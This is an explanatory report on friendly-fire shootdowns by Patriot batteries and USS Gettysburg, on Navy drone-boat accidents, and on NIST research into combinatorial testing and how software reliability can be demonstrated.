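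It is less clear that the Mode 1 codes would have saved the aircraft. The board thought their absence made the accident more likely, and McCarthy describes them as a second check. But if a power failure disabled the whole IFF system, the Tornado would not have answered in Mode 1 either. The board found no firm evidence that the aircraft had answered any challenge during the mission. Waiting longer might have helped more, since the computer would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed. However, the Army had taught operators to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. The training also covered generic threats and gave little attention to false alarms.

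### A false missile and an order to get ready

Two days later a Patriot radar locked on to an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the battery. Nobody was hurt. *Machine Failing* (Ding, 2024) reports that pilots feared flying near Patriots because the radars locked on to them so often. UPI (2003) reported that Nathan White, a 30-year-old US Navy pilot, named American Patriots among his main concerns in his last email home. On 2 April a Patriot shot down his F/A-18 near Karbala and killed him.

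After the loss of the Tornado, commanders had already ordered the batteries to keep their launchers on standby, so that a battery could stay in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready. According to Hawley, the system then falsely reported a ballistic missile. The officer directing the batteries from battalion headquarters wanted them prepared to fire and ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." Because the batteries were in automatic mode against ballistic missiles, the first available launcher fired.

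Bringing a launcher to ready had been a preparatory step before the safeguard, but under the new rule it removed the last barrier to an automatic launch, so the order had the effect of an order to fire. Hawley thinks the officer either did not know which mode the batteries were in or forgot under pressure. An Army board recommended a reprimand because the officer had not stopped the missile after launch. Hawley considered this unfair and attributed it to hindsight.

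Ricks (2004), in *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet*, reported that a military investigation held operators at two Patriot batteries responsible. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, the investigators found that soldiers had violated standard launch procedures, but the investigators' public summary did not explain why the batteries had mistaken the aircraft for a missile. Hawley, by contrast, says that the crews in both shootdowns did what the Army had trained them to do. Both accounts may be partly right, because soldiers can break a written procedure while following habits they learned in training.

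Hawley says that the false missile was later attributed to radar interference. According to the Arms Control Association's *Army Report Details Patriot Record in Iraq War*, the Army air defence command's history of the war described a "cluttered cyberspace" in which electronic signals disrupted one another, but said only that this could have contributed to the shootdown.

In April 2004, Theodore Postol, a weapons expert at MIT, offered a more specific explanation in *An Informed Guess About Why Patriot Fired Upon Friendly Aircraft*. He suggested that two nearby Patriot radars had tracked the same aircraft. A radar measures distance by timing how long its pulse takes to return. If a second radar works in the same way, the first may receive the second one's pulse after it bounces off the aircraft and treat it as its own. If that pulse arrives a ten-thousandth of a second late, the radar places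 a second target about 15 kilometres beyond the real one, because light covers 30 kilometres in that time and the distance to a target is half the round trip. With some combinations of aircraft altitude and distance between the radars, the false target would appear to fall like a short-range ballistic missile.

This explanation is Postol's conjecture, as his paper's title indicates, and it relies on estimated battery positions. Ding presents the "ghost tracks" as fact, although one of the two sources Ding cites is Postol's paper. If Postol was right, the shootdown involved an interaction fault that no test of a single battery could have revealed, since each radar would have been working properly. The explanation does not apply to the Tornado, which the computer misidentified as an anti-radiation missile.

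### Nine missiles among 41,000 flights

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee of outside advisers to the Pentagon, reviewed all three incidents. It considered Patriot a substantial success against missiles. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and eight of the engagements were clear successes and the ninth a probable one. The board found three shortcomings behind the friendly-fire incidents:

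- Mode 4 IFF "performed very poorly". Training exercises had shown this for years, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it.
- Air defence systems did not reliably share what they knew about aircraft, so a Patriot battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot worked largely automatically, and the Army trained operators to trust its software. This suited a heavy missile attack but was a poor match for the war in Iraq.

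In 30 days coalition aircraft made about 41,000 flights over an area with about 60 Patriot units. If every unit had observed every flight once, there would have been 41,000 × 60, or 2.46 million, opportunities for a mistake. If one observation in a million ended in a shot at a friendly aircraft, the expected loss would be two or three aircraft, with about a 91% chance of losing at least one. No radar covered the whole area, but one radar could observe the same aircraft several times, and the board put the number of possible observations in the millions. The two actual losses amount to about 0.005% of flights.

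How far operators should trust an alarm depends on the ratio of missiles to friendly flights. Suppose the software recognises every enemy missile but mistakes one friendly flight in 1,000 for a missile. With the same nine missiles and 41,000 friendly flights, it raises nine true alarms and 41 false ones, so an operator who always trusts the alarm is right 18% of the time. In a mass attack with 1,000 missiles and 1,000 friendly flights, it raises 1,000 true alarms and one false one, so the operator is right 99.9% of the time.

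By Hawley's count, only two of Patriot's 11 engagements were against friendly aircraft, so either the real software did better than this example or its operators rejected some of its alarms. But for 99% of alarms to be true in the conditions of 2003, the software could have mistaken no more than about one flight in 450,000 for a missile. The advice to trust the system therefore depended on the assumption that enemy missiles would make up a large share of the objects the radar detected. When that share fell, the system could become untrustworthy even if the software worked exactly as before.

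The Defense Science Board recommended repairing Mode 4, setting up safe corridors for returning aircraft, and giving operators more control through new software, displays and training. But operators need time to use that control. According to the Arms Control Association, the Army's history says crews had to detect and engage Iraq's short-range FROG-7 missiles within about 90 seconds. In that time, an operator with no information beyond what the computer displays may only be able to approve the computer's choice more slowly.

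Identification problems persist. The cruiser USS Gettysburg shot down an American F/A-18 in December 2024. The Associated Press's *F-16 crashed in the Mideast after 'incorrect targeting' by another US aircraft* (2026) lists three American F-15Es that Kuwait's air defences shot down in March 2026. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Kuwaiti F/A-18 Aircraft Suspected of Shooting Down US F-15s* reports that investigators suspect a Kuwaiti fighter, so on present evidence those three losses should not be attributed to Patriot.

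### Three theories of military accidents

Researchers disagree about why systems like Patriot fail. According to normal accident theory, which the sociologist Charles Perrow set out in 1984, accidents are unavoidable in systems whose parts interact in ways people cannot foresee and are tightly coupled, meaning that a fault spreads before anyone can stop it. Researchers who study high reliability organisations, such as the US Navy's nuclear-powered aircraft carriers, argue that an organisation can run dangerous technology safely if it learns from failures, defers to experienced people and moves authority up or down as the situation requires.

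Ding, a political scientist at George Washington University, thinks both schools begin their analysis too late, after a system is already in service. Ding's theory traces accidents to how a military buys software. The US Defense Department has usually followed the waterfall model, in which contractors complete the requirements, design, programming and testing in sequence. Operators try the system only near the end, when changing its basic design is too expensive. They then have to cope with confusing displays and known faults.

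Normal accident theory fits the loss of the F/A-18 best. A false track coincided with a new standby rule and an ambiguous order, and the launcher fired before anyone could sort out the confusion. The theory also fits the Tornado loss better than Ding allows. The IFF fault, the broad criteria and the missing data link were each foreseeable, but the accident required all three on the same night. The theory fits Dhahran badly, because the Army understood the fault and had already written the correction. It also gives little practical guidance, since saying that accidents are inevitable does not help an engineer choose between repairing Mode 4 and narrowing the missile criteria.

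The Army also lacked the habits of a high reliability organisation. It had seen Mode 4 fail in exercises, and Hawley had warned it about the automatic mode. Ding cites the defence analyst Paul Scharre, who found that operational tests had revealed the risk of mistaking aircraft for anti-radiation missiles, but the Army neither corrected it nor covered it in training. Ding objects that even experienced operators would have had too little time and information to overrule the computer. This is true of a crew on its own, but the British board thought a short delay or a better view of the airspace would probably have saved the Tornado. A more careful organisation could also have barred batteries from operating with only one means of identification.

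Ding's theory best explains why known faults persisted. The Army awarded Raytheon a contract to modernise Patriot's software in 1985, and according to Ding the company followed the waterfall model. After the shootdowns, the Army Research Laboratory began a study of Patriot operators' alertness that grew to cover 20 years of the system's development. Its researchers warned against putting too much blame on the operators. The reuse of Safeguard's logic also supports Ding's theory, because that choice came long before any of the 2003 crews joined the Army.

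The theory explains less about the parts of the 2003 accidents that lay outside Patriot. The Defense Science Board said the problems with identification and shared information went beyond Patriot. No change in Raytheon's methods would have fixed the Tornado's power supply or delivered the battery's communications equipment. Ding also argues that the development process can explain why a system became so complex or its operators so poorly prepared. That makes the theory hard to refute, because almost any flaw in a weapon can be traced to an earlier decision.

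Dhahran supports Ding's argument less well than *Machine Failing* suggests. Ding blames a disconnect between the Army's users and the software contractors, and the Army's wrong guess about how long the system would run supports this. But the Army modified Patriot's software six times during the war, partly in response to reports from users, rather than following a slow waterfall process. If Skeel is right, one of those quick changes made the clock error dangerous. Frequent updates help only if programmers find every part of the program that a change affects.

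Ding's evidence for faster, more cooperative development comes from Kessel Run, a US Air Force software unit whose planning tool scheduled flights during the evacuation of Kabul in 2021. When the tool began to fail under the load, engineers repaired it within 12 hours with users' help. Ding acknowledges that this was a single mission and that a mistake there would have had different consequences, such as an aircraft taking off without a tanker to refuel it.

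## USS Gettysburg and the US Navy's drone boats: integration failures in 2024 and 2025

Early on 22 December 2024, the American cruiser USS Gettysburg fired missiles at two US Navy F/A-18F Super Hornets returning to the aircraft carrier Harry S. Truman in the Red Sea. The first missile destroyed a jet moments after its two crew members ejected. The second passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet. Gettysburg had also targeted a third Super Hornet but did not fire at it. The cruiser had several ways to recognise friendly aircraft, whereas the Patriot crew that shot down the British Tornado had almost no way to check what its computer displayed.

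The Navy released a 152-page investigation report on 4 December 2025, with many of the conclusions blacked out. Investigators found that equipment faults had weakened the ship's ability to identify aircraft and that its crew could have avoided the shooting.

### How an Aegis ship recognises a friendly aircraft

Gettysburg directed air defence for the carrier's strike group, the warships that sail with the Truman and protect it. The cruiser's Aegis weapon system connects its main radar, computers and missiles and automates much of the work of following objects in the air and at sea. For each object the radar detects, Aegis keeps a track, a continuously updated record of its position, course and identity. Sailors in the ship's combat information center watch the tracks and advise the captain on what to engage.

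Radar shows where an object is, but often not whose it is. Gettysburg had four other sources for that:

- **IFF.** Friendly aircraft answer the ship's challenge in Mode 5, an encrypted mode newer than the Mode 4 that Patriot used in 2003.
- **Link 16.** Ships and aircraft exchange data over this radio network. Each aircraft uses it to send messages that give its own position and identity.
- **Cooperative Engagement Capability (CEC).** This network shares tracks between ships and aircraft, so that one ship can use what another has detected.
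- **Electronic warfare equipment.** It can recognise an aircraft by the signals of its radar.

The ship's software has to match each report to the right track, a step called correlation. Suppose a jet flies at 130 metres per second and the software links an IFF reply to a track only if their positions are within 2 kilometres of each other. If a fault delays the reply by 30 seconds, the jet will have moved 3.9 kilometres and the software will leave the track unidentified. These figures are invented, but they show how identification can fail even when the aircraft answers and the radar works.

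In early 2025, Kevin Eyer, a retired Navy captain who commanded three Aegis cruisers, described the firing rules in Station HYPO's *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears a Crown*. When a strike group is under attack, its ships are expected to shoot anything they have not positively identified as friendly. Before any launch, Aegis automatically sends a Mode 5 challenge, and it blocks the launch if the target answers correctly. If the ship's software loses the answer before it reaches the program that controls the launch, a friendly jet looks the same as a silent enemy missile, as the Tornado did to the Patriot battery.

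### The night of the shooting

The strike group had just made its first attack on the Houthis, the Yemeni movement that had been firing at ships in the Red Sea. The Houthis responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the Americans expected, and commanders reassigned some of the attacking jets to defend the ships. The change surprised the cruiser's captain, who called superiors to voice concern, according to Air Force Times.

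Link 16 failed for about three hours that evening but was working again more than two hours before the shooting. Sailors had seen its performance decline for weeks. The IFF system had also failed repeatedly. According to The Washington Times (2025), a new shift took over in the combat information center while the jets were returning, and the new operators did not know that IFF was malfunctioning.

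Two other sources of information were impaired. Gettysburg was recovering a helicopter, so its crew had reduced the coverage of the main radar until shortly before the launches. An E-2D Hawkeye radar aircraft was overhead but had trouble with its radar. The cruiser's crew believed all friendly aircraft had landed. They labelled the two Super Hornets "unknown", then mistook them for anti-ship missiles.

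The cruiser fired both missiles within about a minute. Someone on a voice circuit called, "Stop shooting at us." The strike group's battle watch captain, the officer overseeing the fight for the admiral, did not order the ship to cease fire for almost five minutes. By then the first missile had destroyed one jet and the second had missed the other.

### Faults at the connections

The War Zone's *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet* quotes the investigation in the most detail. Sailors described several intermittent IFF faults: out-of-date IFF data on their screens, Mode 5 replies that did not appear, and IFF data that did not correlate with CEC. The correlation failure is the clearest sign of a fault between two systems. The replies may have failed to appear because of a fault in the IFF equipment, the display or the link between them, and the published passages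 do not establish which.

A Navy officer told reporters that the problem with IFF's interoperability with other systems was "not just a cruiser issue" but existed "across the board". The officer also said that the Navy had found a number of software problems in Aegis that put crews at risk in combat. The spread of the IFF problem is strong evidence of a design fault, because a worn cable or failed circuit board on Gettysburg would not have affected other ships.

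Eyer offers a more specific explanation. Reports from the ship's identification systems pass through an Aegis program called Command and Decision, and Eyer says the Navy delivered a rushed version of it without telling the ship about its faults. The program could hold up Mode 5 replies, Link 16 position messages and electronic warfare reports. One sailor recognised the jet from its radar signals and pressed a button to report this, but the report got stuck in the computer. Eyer says the Navy had known about that fault since 2021.

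If this is right, the ship's checks were less independent than they seemed, because one fault in the shared program could block all three reports at once. This would be a common-mode failure, like the simultaneous shutdown of Ariane 5's two identical inertial units, but the ship's sources were different and the shared weakness was the program that combined them.

Eyer relied on unnamed informants and wrote about nine months before the Navy released its report. The investigation supports parts of Eyer's account, because it also lists IFF and Link 16 position messages among the ship's deficiencies. But the published quotations do not confirm that one program blocked all three types of message. Eyer also says the jet was reportedly not transmitting on Link 16 when Gettysburg fired. If so, the jet sent no Link 16 position message for the ship's software to lose.

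Eyer also writes that at least one operator had received a correct Mode 5 reply from the jet, but the ship then reduced its radar coverage to protect a landing helicopter. When the radar detected the jet again, the crew identified it as an incoming missile. An identity belongs to a track, so when the ship loses a track, the crew or the ship's systems have to identify the aircraft again. Reducing radar coverage near a helicopter and requiring a fresh identification to avoid mistakes are both sensible precautions, but together they removed a correct identification when the crew could not easily replace it.

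Testing the IFF equipment alone would not reveal faults of this kind. Engineers would need to connect the real systems and simulate a crowded sky, delayed replies, a Link 16 failure and a helicopter landing. The Navy has had a network of shore sites that connects real combat systems, including Aegis, over simulated data links. It has not said publicly whether tests there or elsewhere revealed the faults before the shooting.

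The ship's software could also have distinguished tracks labeled "unknown" because the aircraft failed to answer a working challenge from those labeled "unknown" because the ship's IFF was broken. A contract between the IFF equipment and Aegis could require a warning whenever replies were out of date, so that a new shift would not have to learn about the fault from the previous one.

### Software, training and command

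Investigators found that the captain's decision to fire was "wrong when measured against the totality of information available", and that the captain had "low situational awareness" that the crew could not help restore. Task & Purpose's *Navy cruiser mistook fighter jets for incoming missiles during chaotic night* quotes their conclusion that sailors across the strike group had enough information and time to prevent the shooting but failed to provide "forceful backup", the Navy's term for speaking up firmly to stop a colleague's mistake. The admiral in charge of the group should have stopped Gettysburg from firing at the second jet.

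Gettysburg's crew had practised little with the ships and aircraft it was protecting. The ship operated with the strike group on only seven of the 45 days before the shooting. It returned to the Red Sea three or four days before the shooting and took no part in planning the attack on the Houthis. One strike group official said the joint training had moved through a list of tasks without leaving time to learn from what went wrong.

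The software faults alone were not enough to cause the shooting. More than 30 American warships had taken part in the Navy's sustained combat operations, and the IFF problem was widespread, but none of the others is known to have shot down an American jet. A crew that knew its IFF was unreliable could have called the aircraft by radio or waited for the carrier to confirm where its jets were. Eyer calls the engagement "inevitable" once the faults coincided, but this conflicts with Eyer's statement that several people could have stopped it.

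Training does not fully explain the incident either. An undertrained crew with a working IFF system would probably have seen the Super Hornets marked as friendly, and according to Eyer, Aegis would have blocked the launch. The sailors mistakenly trusted systems that were usually reliable, and investigators described an "expectation and false belief" that Link 16 and IFF were working. Better training could have made the crew more suspicious, but the Navy also had to correct the software because it can't expect every crew to compensate for hidden faults.

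The Navy's public summary, U.S. Fleet Forces Command's *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), attributes the shooting to too little integrated training, weak backup on the cruiser and poor cohesion in the strike group, without mentioning software or IFF. On the same day, senior officers told reporters that the Navy had spent more than $55 million since the shooting on correcting Aegis deficiencies and had started 15 training initiatives. The $55 million covers Aegis problems generally, not the IFF repair specifically.

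Eyer had predicted that the Navy would blame one captain. The investigators held the captain responsible, but they also concluded that people at several levels could have prevented the shooting. Vice Admiral George Wikoff, the fleet commander, accepted personal fault for not assessing the combined effect of the ship's equipment problems and the group's limited training. The captain's departure in January 2025 is weak evidence of punishment, since The Washington Times reports that it came after a standard two-year tour.

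### Faster updates to combat systems

The Navy now updates its combat systems more often. Rear Admiral Thomas Dickinson, who manages them, told Taylor (2026, *War on Iran gives U.S. Navy real-time view of combat system performance*) that automated testing and virtualised systems, which imitate a ship's computers in software, help the Navy send corrections to deployed ships faster. In May 2026 Lockheed Martin delivered a new version of Aegis that begins a planned six-month cycle of updates and certifications (Taylor, 2026, *Integrated Combat System baseline delivered to U.S. Navy by Lockheed Martin*).

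A shorter cycle would let the Navy correct faults like the ones on Gettysburg sooner. But each update can break a connection that worked before, as the partial change to Patriot's clock routine apparently did, so regression tests have to cover the connections between Aegis, IFF, Link 16 and CEC as well as the program that changed.

CBS News' *Downing of U.S. F-16 fighter jet near Strait of Hormuz* reports that another American aircraft shot down an American F-16 on 4 December 2026 and that the investigation is still under way. Investigators have not publicly established that an interaction fault caused that loss or the loss of three American F-15Es over Kuwait in March 2026. A missed radio call or a pilot's misjudgement could produce the same outcome.

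### Two drone boat accidents

The Navy is also buying small uncrewed boats whose hulls and control software can come from different companies. Two accidents in the summer of 2025 suggest that the two may have worked badly together, but the evidence is much weaker than for Gettysburg.

Both incidents involved the Global Autonomous Reconnaissance Craft (GARC), a 16-foot boat from BlackSea Technologies. On 23 June a support boat was towing a GARC during a Navy test when the GARC suddenly accelerated. The support boat capsized, throwing its captain into the water. The captain was rescued and declined medical treatment. The Maritime Executive's *New Video Shows Rare Drone-on-Drone Boat Collision off California* (2025) says someone had accidentally sent a command that started the engine. The Navy has not confirmed this.

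The second accident happened in July, during a test off California meant to show the Pentagon's best autonomous boats. One boat stopped unexpectedly, and while officials were trying to fix a software problem, another boat hit its right side, rode over its deck and landed back in the water. The stopped boat appears to have been a Corsair, made by Saronic, and the other a GARC. Reuters verified video of the collision through two sources and details such as the GARC's identification number.

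The main account of the causes comes from one anonymous source with direct knowledge of the matter, who spoke to the Reuters reporter David Jeans. The source attributed both accidents to software failures and human error, including breakdowns in communication between the boats' onboard systems and external autonomy software. The Navy, BlackSea and Saronic declined to comment. Jeans also reported that the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit had indefinitely paused a contract worth nearly $20 million with L3Harris, which supplied autonomy software for some of the boats. L3Harris said it stood behind the safety of its product. The pause followed the collision, but the Pentagon gave no reason for it, so it does not show that L3Harris's software was at fault.

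The source's explanation is plausible because autonomy software and onboard systems need compatible rules for what happens when they lose contact. The autonomy software might choose a boat's course and speed, while the onboard system runs the engine and reports the boat's condition. One designer might have a boat stop if it loses commands, so that it can't run out of control. Another might have it hold its last course, so that a brief interruption doesn't leave it drifting. Either rule can be reasonable for a boat operating alone, but if two boats with different rules lose contact at the same time, one may stop in the other's path.

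Nobody has established that this happened off California. The public reports do not say which software controlled the moving boat, whether a person was steering it, or whether it had detected the stationary one. At 22 knots, the speed at which BlackSea quotes the boat's range, a GARC covers 100 metres in about nine seconds, so people diagnosing a fault on one boat would have had little time to stop another. If someone accidentally commanded the towed GARC's engine to start, the fault may have been that nothing locked the engine during towing, and lost communication may have played a smaller part.

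The Navy does not appear to have published findings on either accident, but an audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO) describes an organisational weakness that could produce such faults. GAO completed a classified version in March 2025, before both accidents, and released a public version in 2026. According to an article about the audit in The Maritime Executive, the Navy managed its uncrewed boats, submarines and aircraft in separate offices, and no office was responsible for the technologies they all needed. GAO's examples of these technologies include advanced sensors, control systems and artificial intelligence.

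The auditors also criticised the Navy for setting requirements before it had developed the technology, which resembles Ding's complaint about Patriot. In late 2025 the Navy moved about 200 projects from 25 offices into a single organisation for robotic systems. That could make it easier to assign responsibility for a connection between two suppliers' products, though the auditors do not link the old arrangement to either accident.

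Military Times' *US Navy deploys GARC uncrewed surface vessel in first live-fire training exercise* (2026) reports that American forces used three Corsairs to strike an Iranian naval base in July 2026, the first time they had used sea drones in combat. That month a GARC also took part in sinking a retired warship off Hawaii. These operations show that the boats can complete a mission, but not whether the Navy corrected the faults of 2025, because a successful attack may not reproduce the conditions of a crowded test or a tow.

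The Navy is also giving the GARC new roles. Sarah Weinstein, who commanded the division that operates it, said in June 2026 that the boat's designers had intended "a limited skill set" and that her division had extended its use to escort and surveillance. Each new role reuses the boat in conditions that its earlier tests may not have covered. For example, a GARC escorting a ship has to stay close to a much larger vessel whose crew may change course without warning.

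## The NIST failure studies: which combinations to test, and what testing can prove

Engineers ran many tests on both Ariane 5 and the 737 MAX, but never with the combination of conditions that later caused the crashes. They could not have tested every combination. A device with 20 inputs that can each take 10 values has 10²⁰ possible settings, and a computer that tried a million of them every second would need about three million years to try them all, so testers have to choose which ones to try. In 1999 researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) began studying old failure reports to find out how many conditions usually have to coincide before software fails.

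### How many conditions a failure needs

The NIST studies started with medical devices. In *Failure Modes in Medical Device Software*, Wallace and Kuhn reviewed 15 years of FDA recall data. One ventilator could fail when its altitude setting was 0 metres and it delivered less than 2.2 litres a minute, so that failure needed two conditions. Only 109 of the 342 recalls of software-controlled devices gave enough detail to count the conditions.

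Kuhn and Reilly (2002), in *An Investigation of the Applicability of Design of Experiments to Software Testing*, then counted conditions in 194 bug reports from the Mozilla web browser and 171 from the Apache web server. In 2004 Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo, in *Software Fault Interactions and Implications for Software Testing*, added 329 error reports from a large NASA system for scientific data, which was still in development. Kuhn, Kacker and Lei (2010), in *Practical Combinatorial Testing*, put the results side by side. Each row includes the failures in the rows above it:

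| Conditions needed | Medical devices | Browser | Server | NASA system |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | 66% | 29% | 42% | 68% |
| Two or fewer | 97% | 76% | 70% | 93% |
| Three or fewer | 99% | 95% | 89% | 98% |
| Four or fewer | 100% | 97% | 96% | 100% |
| Six or fewer | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

Kuhn, Kacker and Lei call this pattern the interaction rule: one or two factors cause most failures, and progressively fewer failures involve three or more. After thousands of reports, NIST's *Our Research Program* still gives six as the largest number of factors involved in a failure. Failures may involve few factors because most decisions in a program are simple. In avionics code from two aircraft models, 74% of 7,685 decisions depended on a single variable and 98% on three or fewer, although one depended on 19.

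The reports are a biased sample, though, because they cover only failures that somebody triggered, noticed and described. Kuhn and Reilly warned that the bugs people found may have been the easier ones. A failure that needs eight conditions could go unreported for years. The medical study also covered only faults that had led to a recall without killing or injuring anyone, so it excluded accidents like those with the Therac-25. Other errors push up the number of conditions a failure seems to need. People who reported server bugs often listed their whole configuration, when perhaps only one or two of the settings mattered.

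The failures in medical devices already on the market were about as easy to trigger as those in NASA's unfinished system, and easier than those in the browser and server. Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo had expected faults left in finished products to need rare combinations, because testing should have removed the easy ones. This result weakens the case for relying on a product's maturity.

### Building a covering array

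If every failure can be triggered by t or fewer conditions, a tester can find every failure by trying all combinations of t conditions, without trying every possible input. In t-way testing, every combination of values of any t input parameters occurs in at least one test. A list of tests that does this is called a covering array, and t-way testing with t = 2 is called pairwise testing.

Take three conditions like those on USS Gettysburg. IFF replies arrive on time or late, Link 16 is working or down, and radar coverage is full or reduced. That makes eight combinations. The first two conditions alone have four, so a pairwise set needs at least four tests. To build it, write down those four, then set the radar to "reduced" whenever exactly one of the other two is faulty:

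| Test | IFF replies | Link 16 | Radar coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | On time | Working | Full |
| 2 | On time | Down | Reduced |
| 3 | Late | Working | Reduced |
| 4 | Late | Down | Full |

Any two columns now contain all four pairs of values. The three pairs of columns have 12 pairs of values in total, and each test covers three, so the four tests cover them all without repeats. Test 3 resembles the night of the shooting, but no test combines late replies, a dead link and reduced radar, so these tests would miss a failure that needed all three.

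With three on/off conditions, three-way testing requires all eight combinations, so it saves nothing. The saving grows with the number of conditions. For five, which have 32 combinations, Ministry of Testing's *Software testers unite* gives an array of 6 tests that covers all pairs and one of 11 that covers all triples.

An example NIST often uses has 34 on/off switches, which allow 2³⁴, or about 17 billion, combinations. Trying them all at one test a second would take about 544 years. According to Kuhn, 33 tests are enough to cover every three-way combination and 85 to cover every four-way combination. So few are enough because each test sets all 34 switches at once, and therefore covers one setting of each of the 5,984 groups of three switches. Each group has eight possible settings, which makes 47,872 to cover. Some settings are inevitably repeated across tests, so covering them all takes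 more than the eight tests that would be enough without repetition.

The number of tests needed for t-way coverage grows roughly in proportion to vᵗ × log n, where n is the number of parameters and v the number of values each can take, so raising t adds far more tests than adding parameters does. Kuhn's slides describe a system with ten settings and 184,320 combinations, which needs 32 tests to cover all pairs, 150 for triples, 570 for four-way coverage, 2,413 for five-way and 8,330 for six-way. Choosing tests at random is less efficient. For ten parameters with four values each, a covering array reaches full three-way coverage in 151 tests, while random selection takes more than 900.

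### What the tester has to know first

An array combines only the parameters and values that testers have listed. Kuhn and Reilly considered listing the relevant conditions the harder requirement to meet, because testers must be able to work them out from the specification, and nearly every condition in the browser reports appeared only once. Testers must also exclude combinations that cannot occur. In an example from *An Extensive Empirical Study on Evaluation Metrics for Combinatorial Interaction Testing* (2026), 34 of 36 combinations are valid, and nine tests cover all the valid pairs.

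Most real inputs are continuous, so testers divide each range into classes and assume that every value in a class behaves alike. Suppose a tester of the faster warehouse cart treats all speeds from 201 to 300 centimetres per second as one class and tests only 250. The routine passes because the square of 250 is 62,500, which fits in the 16-bit cell, but it would fail at any speed from 256 up.

Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo count the Ariane 5 accident among the failures that need only one or two conditions, because the trigger was a higher horizontal velocity than Ariane 4's. Strictly, there were two conditions, since the alignment function also had to be still running. Pairwise testing of the real inertial unit would have found the fault if the test values had included an Ariane 5 velocity. But a tester who worked from the unit's specification, which omitted the new trajectory, would have listed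 Ariane 4 velocities, and the unit would have passed even a six-way test set.

Testers must also be able to tell whether a result is correct, a difficulty known as the oracle problem. The easiest approach is to watch for crashes. That would have been enough for the Ariane unit, but not for the Mars Climate Orbiter, where the wrong measurement units did not crash any program. In the 2010 guide, Kuhn and colleagues also suggest writing checks into the code, similar to the contracts Jézéquel and Meyer wanted, or calculating the expected results from a mathematical model. In a smart card trial, combining contracts in the code with t-way tests exposed 80% to 90% of errors.

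### The trouble with pairs, and with time

Pairwise testing became popular before anyone had measured how many faults it misses. Smith, Feather and Muscettola used it on the Remote Agent, software that planned the operations of NASA's Deep Space 1 probe. Kuhn and Reilly report that it found 88% of the faults that affected the correctness of plans or the search for them, but only half of the faults in the interface to the planning engine. It detected only 20% more faults than a simpler set of tests that tried each value once. Kuhn, Kacker and colleagues report that, in other studies, pairwise testing could detect between 50% and 97% of faults.

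NIST's researchers accept the criticism. Their 2010 guide warns that pairwise testing may miss 10% to 40% of bugs or more and is not sufficient for mission-critical software. They recommend testing combinations of more than two parameters, which better algorithms have made practical. *Combinatorial testing for building reliable systems* (Raunak, Kuhn and colleagues, 2024) claims that the method detects nearly as many faults as exhaustive testing with test sets 20 to 700 times smaller. Most of the evidence comes from the group that distributes the method's main free tool, although studies by others have been consistent with it. NIST's *Combinatorial Methods for Trust and Assurance* calls four-way to six-way testing "effectively exhaustive" but adds that there is "no guarantee of finding all defects".

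Raising t doesn't help if a failure depends on the order of events. Kuhn and Reilly wrote in 2002 that the method would not be effective for most real-time software. Two years later, Kuhn, Wallace and Gallo wrote that it might be less effective for real-time software but could suit parts of such systems. This is a serious restriction because safety-critical software is very often real-time.

NIST developed the sequence covering array, a set of tests in which any t events occur in every possible order, with other events allowed in between. For pairs of events, two tests are always enough. For example, a tester can run four events in the order A, B, C, D and then D, C, B, A, so that every pair occurs in both orders. Three events have six possible orders, so larger values of t need more tests.

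Sequence coverage might have led a tester of the Therac-25 to change the treatment mode after finishing data entry. To expose the Tyler fault, the tester would also have needed to list typing speed as a parameter. Similarly, the Patriot clock error becomes a single-condition failure if the tester lists "hours since start-up" as a parameter and includes 100 among its values.

### What failure-free running proves

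Passing a covering array shows that none of the listed combinations, up to the chosen size, made the software fail. It does not give a failure rate, because the tester picked the tests for variety, whereas real use repeats some combinations constantly and almost never produces others. Yet regulators often want a rate, and the most quoted one, for airliners, is less than one catastrophic failure in a billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini (1993), in *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, argue that this is not unreasonable, since a fleet of 1,000 aircraft would still have about a 10% chance of one such failure over 30 years. The requirement formally excludes software faults, and they object that software should not be exempt when engineers quantify every other risk.

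The mathematics of demonstrating such a rate is short. If software fails at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance that it runs for T hours without failing is e^(−λT). To be 99% confident that the rate is below λ, a tester needs a run so long that software with that rate would survive it only 1% of the time. Setting e^(−λT) to 0.01 gives λT = 4.6, so T = 4.6/λ. For 95% confidence the figure is 3/λ. The table applies this formula, which Ladkin and Littlewood (2015), in *Practical Statistical Evaluation of Critical Software*, recommend with many warnings:

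| Failure rate to rule out | Failure-free hours, 95% confidence | Failure-free hours, 99% confidence | The same in years, for one machine |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100,000 hours | 300,000 | 460,000 | 52 |
| One in 10 million hours | 30 million | 46 million | 5,200 |
| One in a billion hours | 3 billion | 4.6 billion | 525,000 |

Even the top row is demanding. Littlewood and Rushby point out that nearly 500,000 hours without a failure support only the lowest reliability level that the international standard IEC 61508 recognises for continuously running critical functions.

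Running many copies at once does not shorten testing enough. Butler and Finelli's *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software* considers a system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a 10-hour mission. With 10,000 copies running, the expected time to the first failure is 114 years.

Butler and Finelli, who worked at NASA's Langley Research Center, also examined two popular ways around the problem. One is to fix each fault as it appears and extrapolate from the improvement. Using data from six experimental programs, Butler and Finelli calculated how long it would take to expose the last fault that had to be fixed before the trend predicted the required reliability. The shortest time for any of the six was 45,000 years.

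Engineers can also have several teams write the same program and let the versions vote. If the versions fail independently, they should very rarely fail together. But Knight and Leveson had 27 versions written and ran each on a million inputs, and the versions failed together far more often than independence predicts. A test of reasonable length can miss this. Suppose each of three versions fails once in 10,000 hours. Independence implies that two will fail together about three times in 100 million hours. If they actually do so once in 100,000 hours, a year of testing will probably show no joint failures, and engineers who assume independence will underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300.

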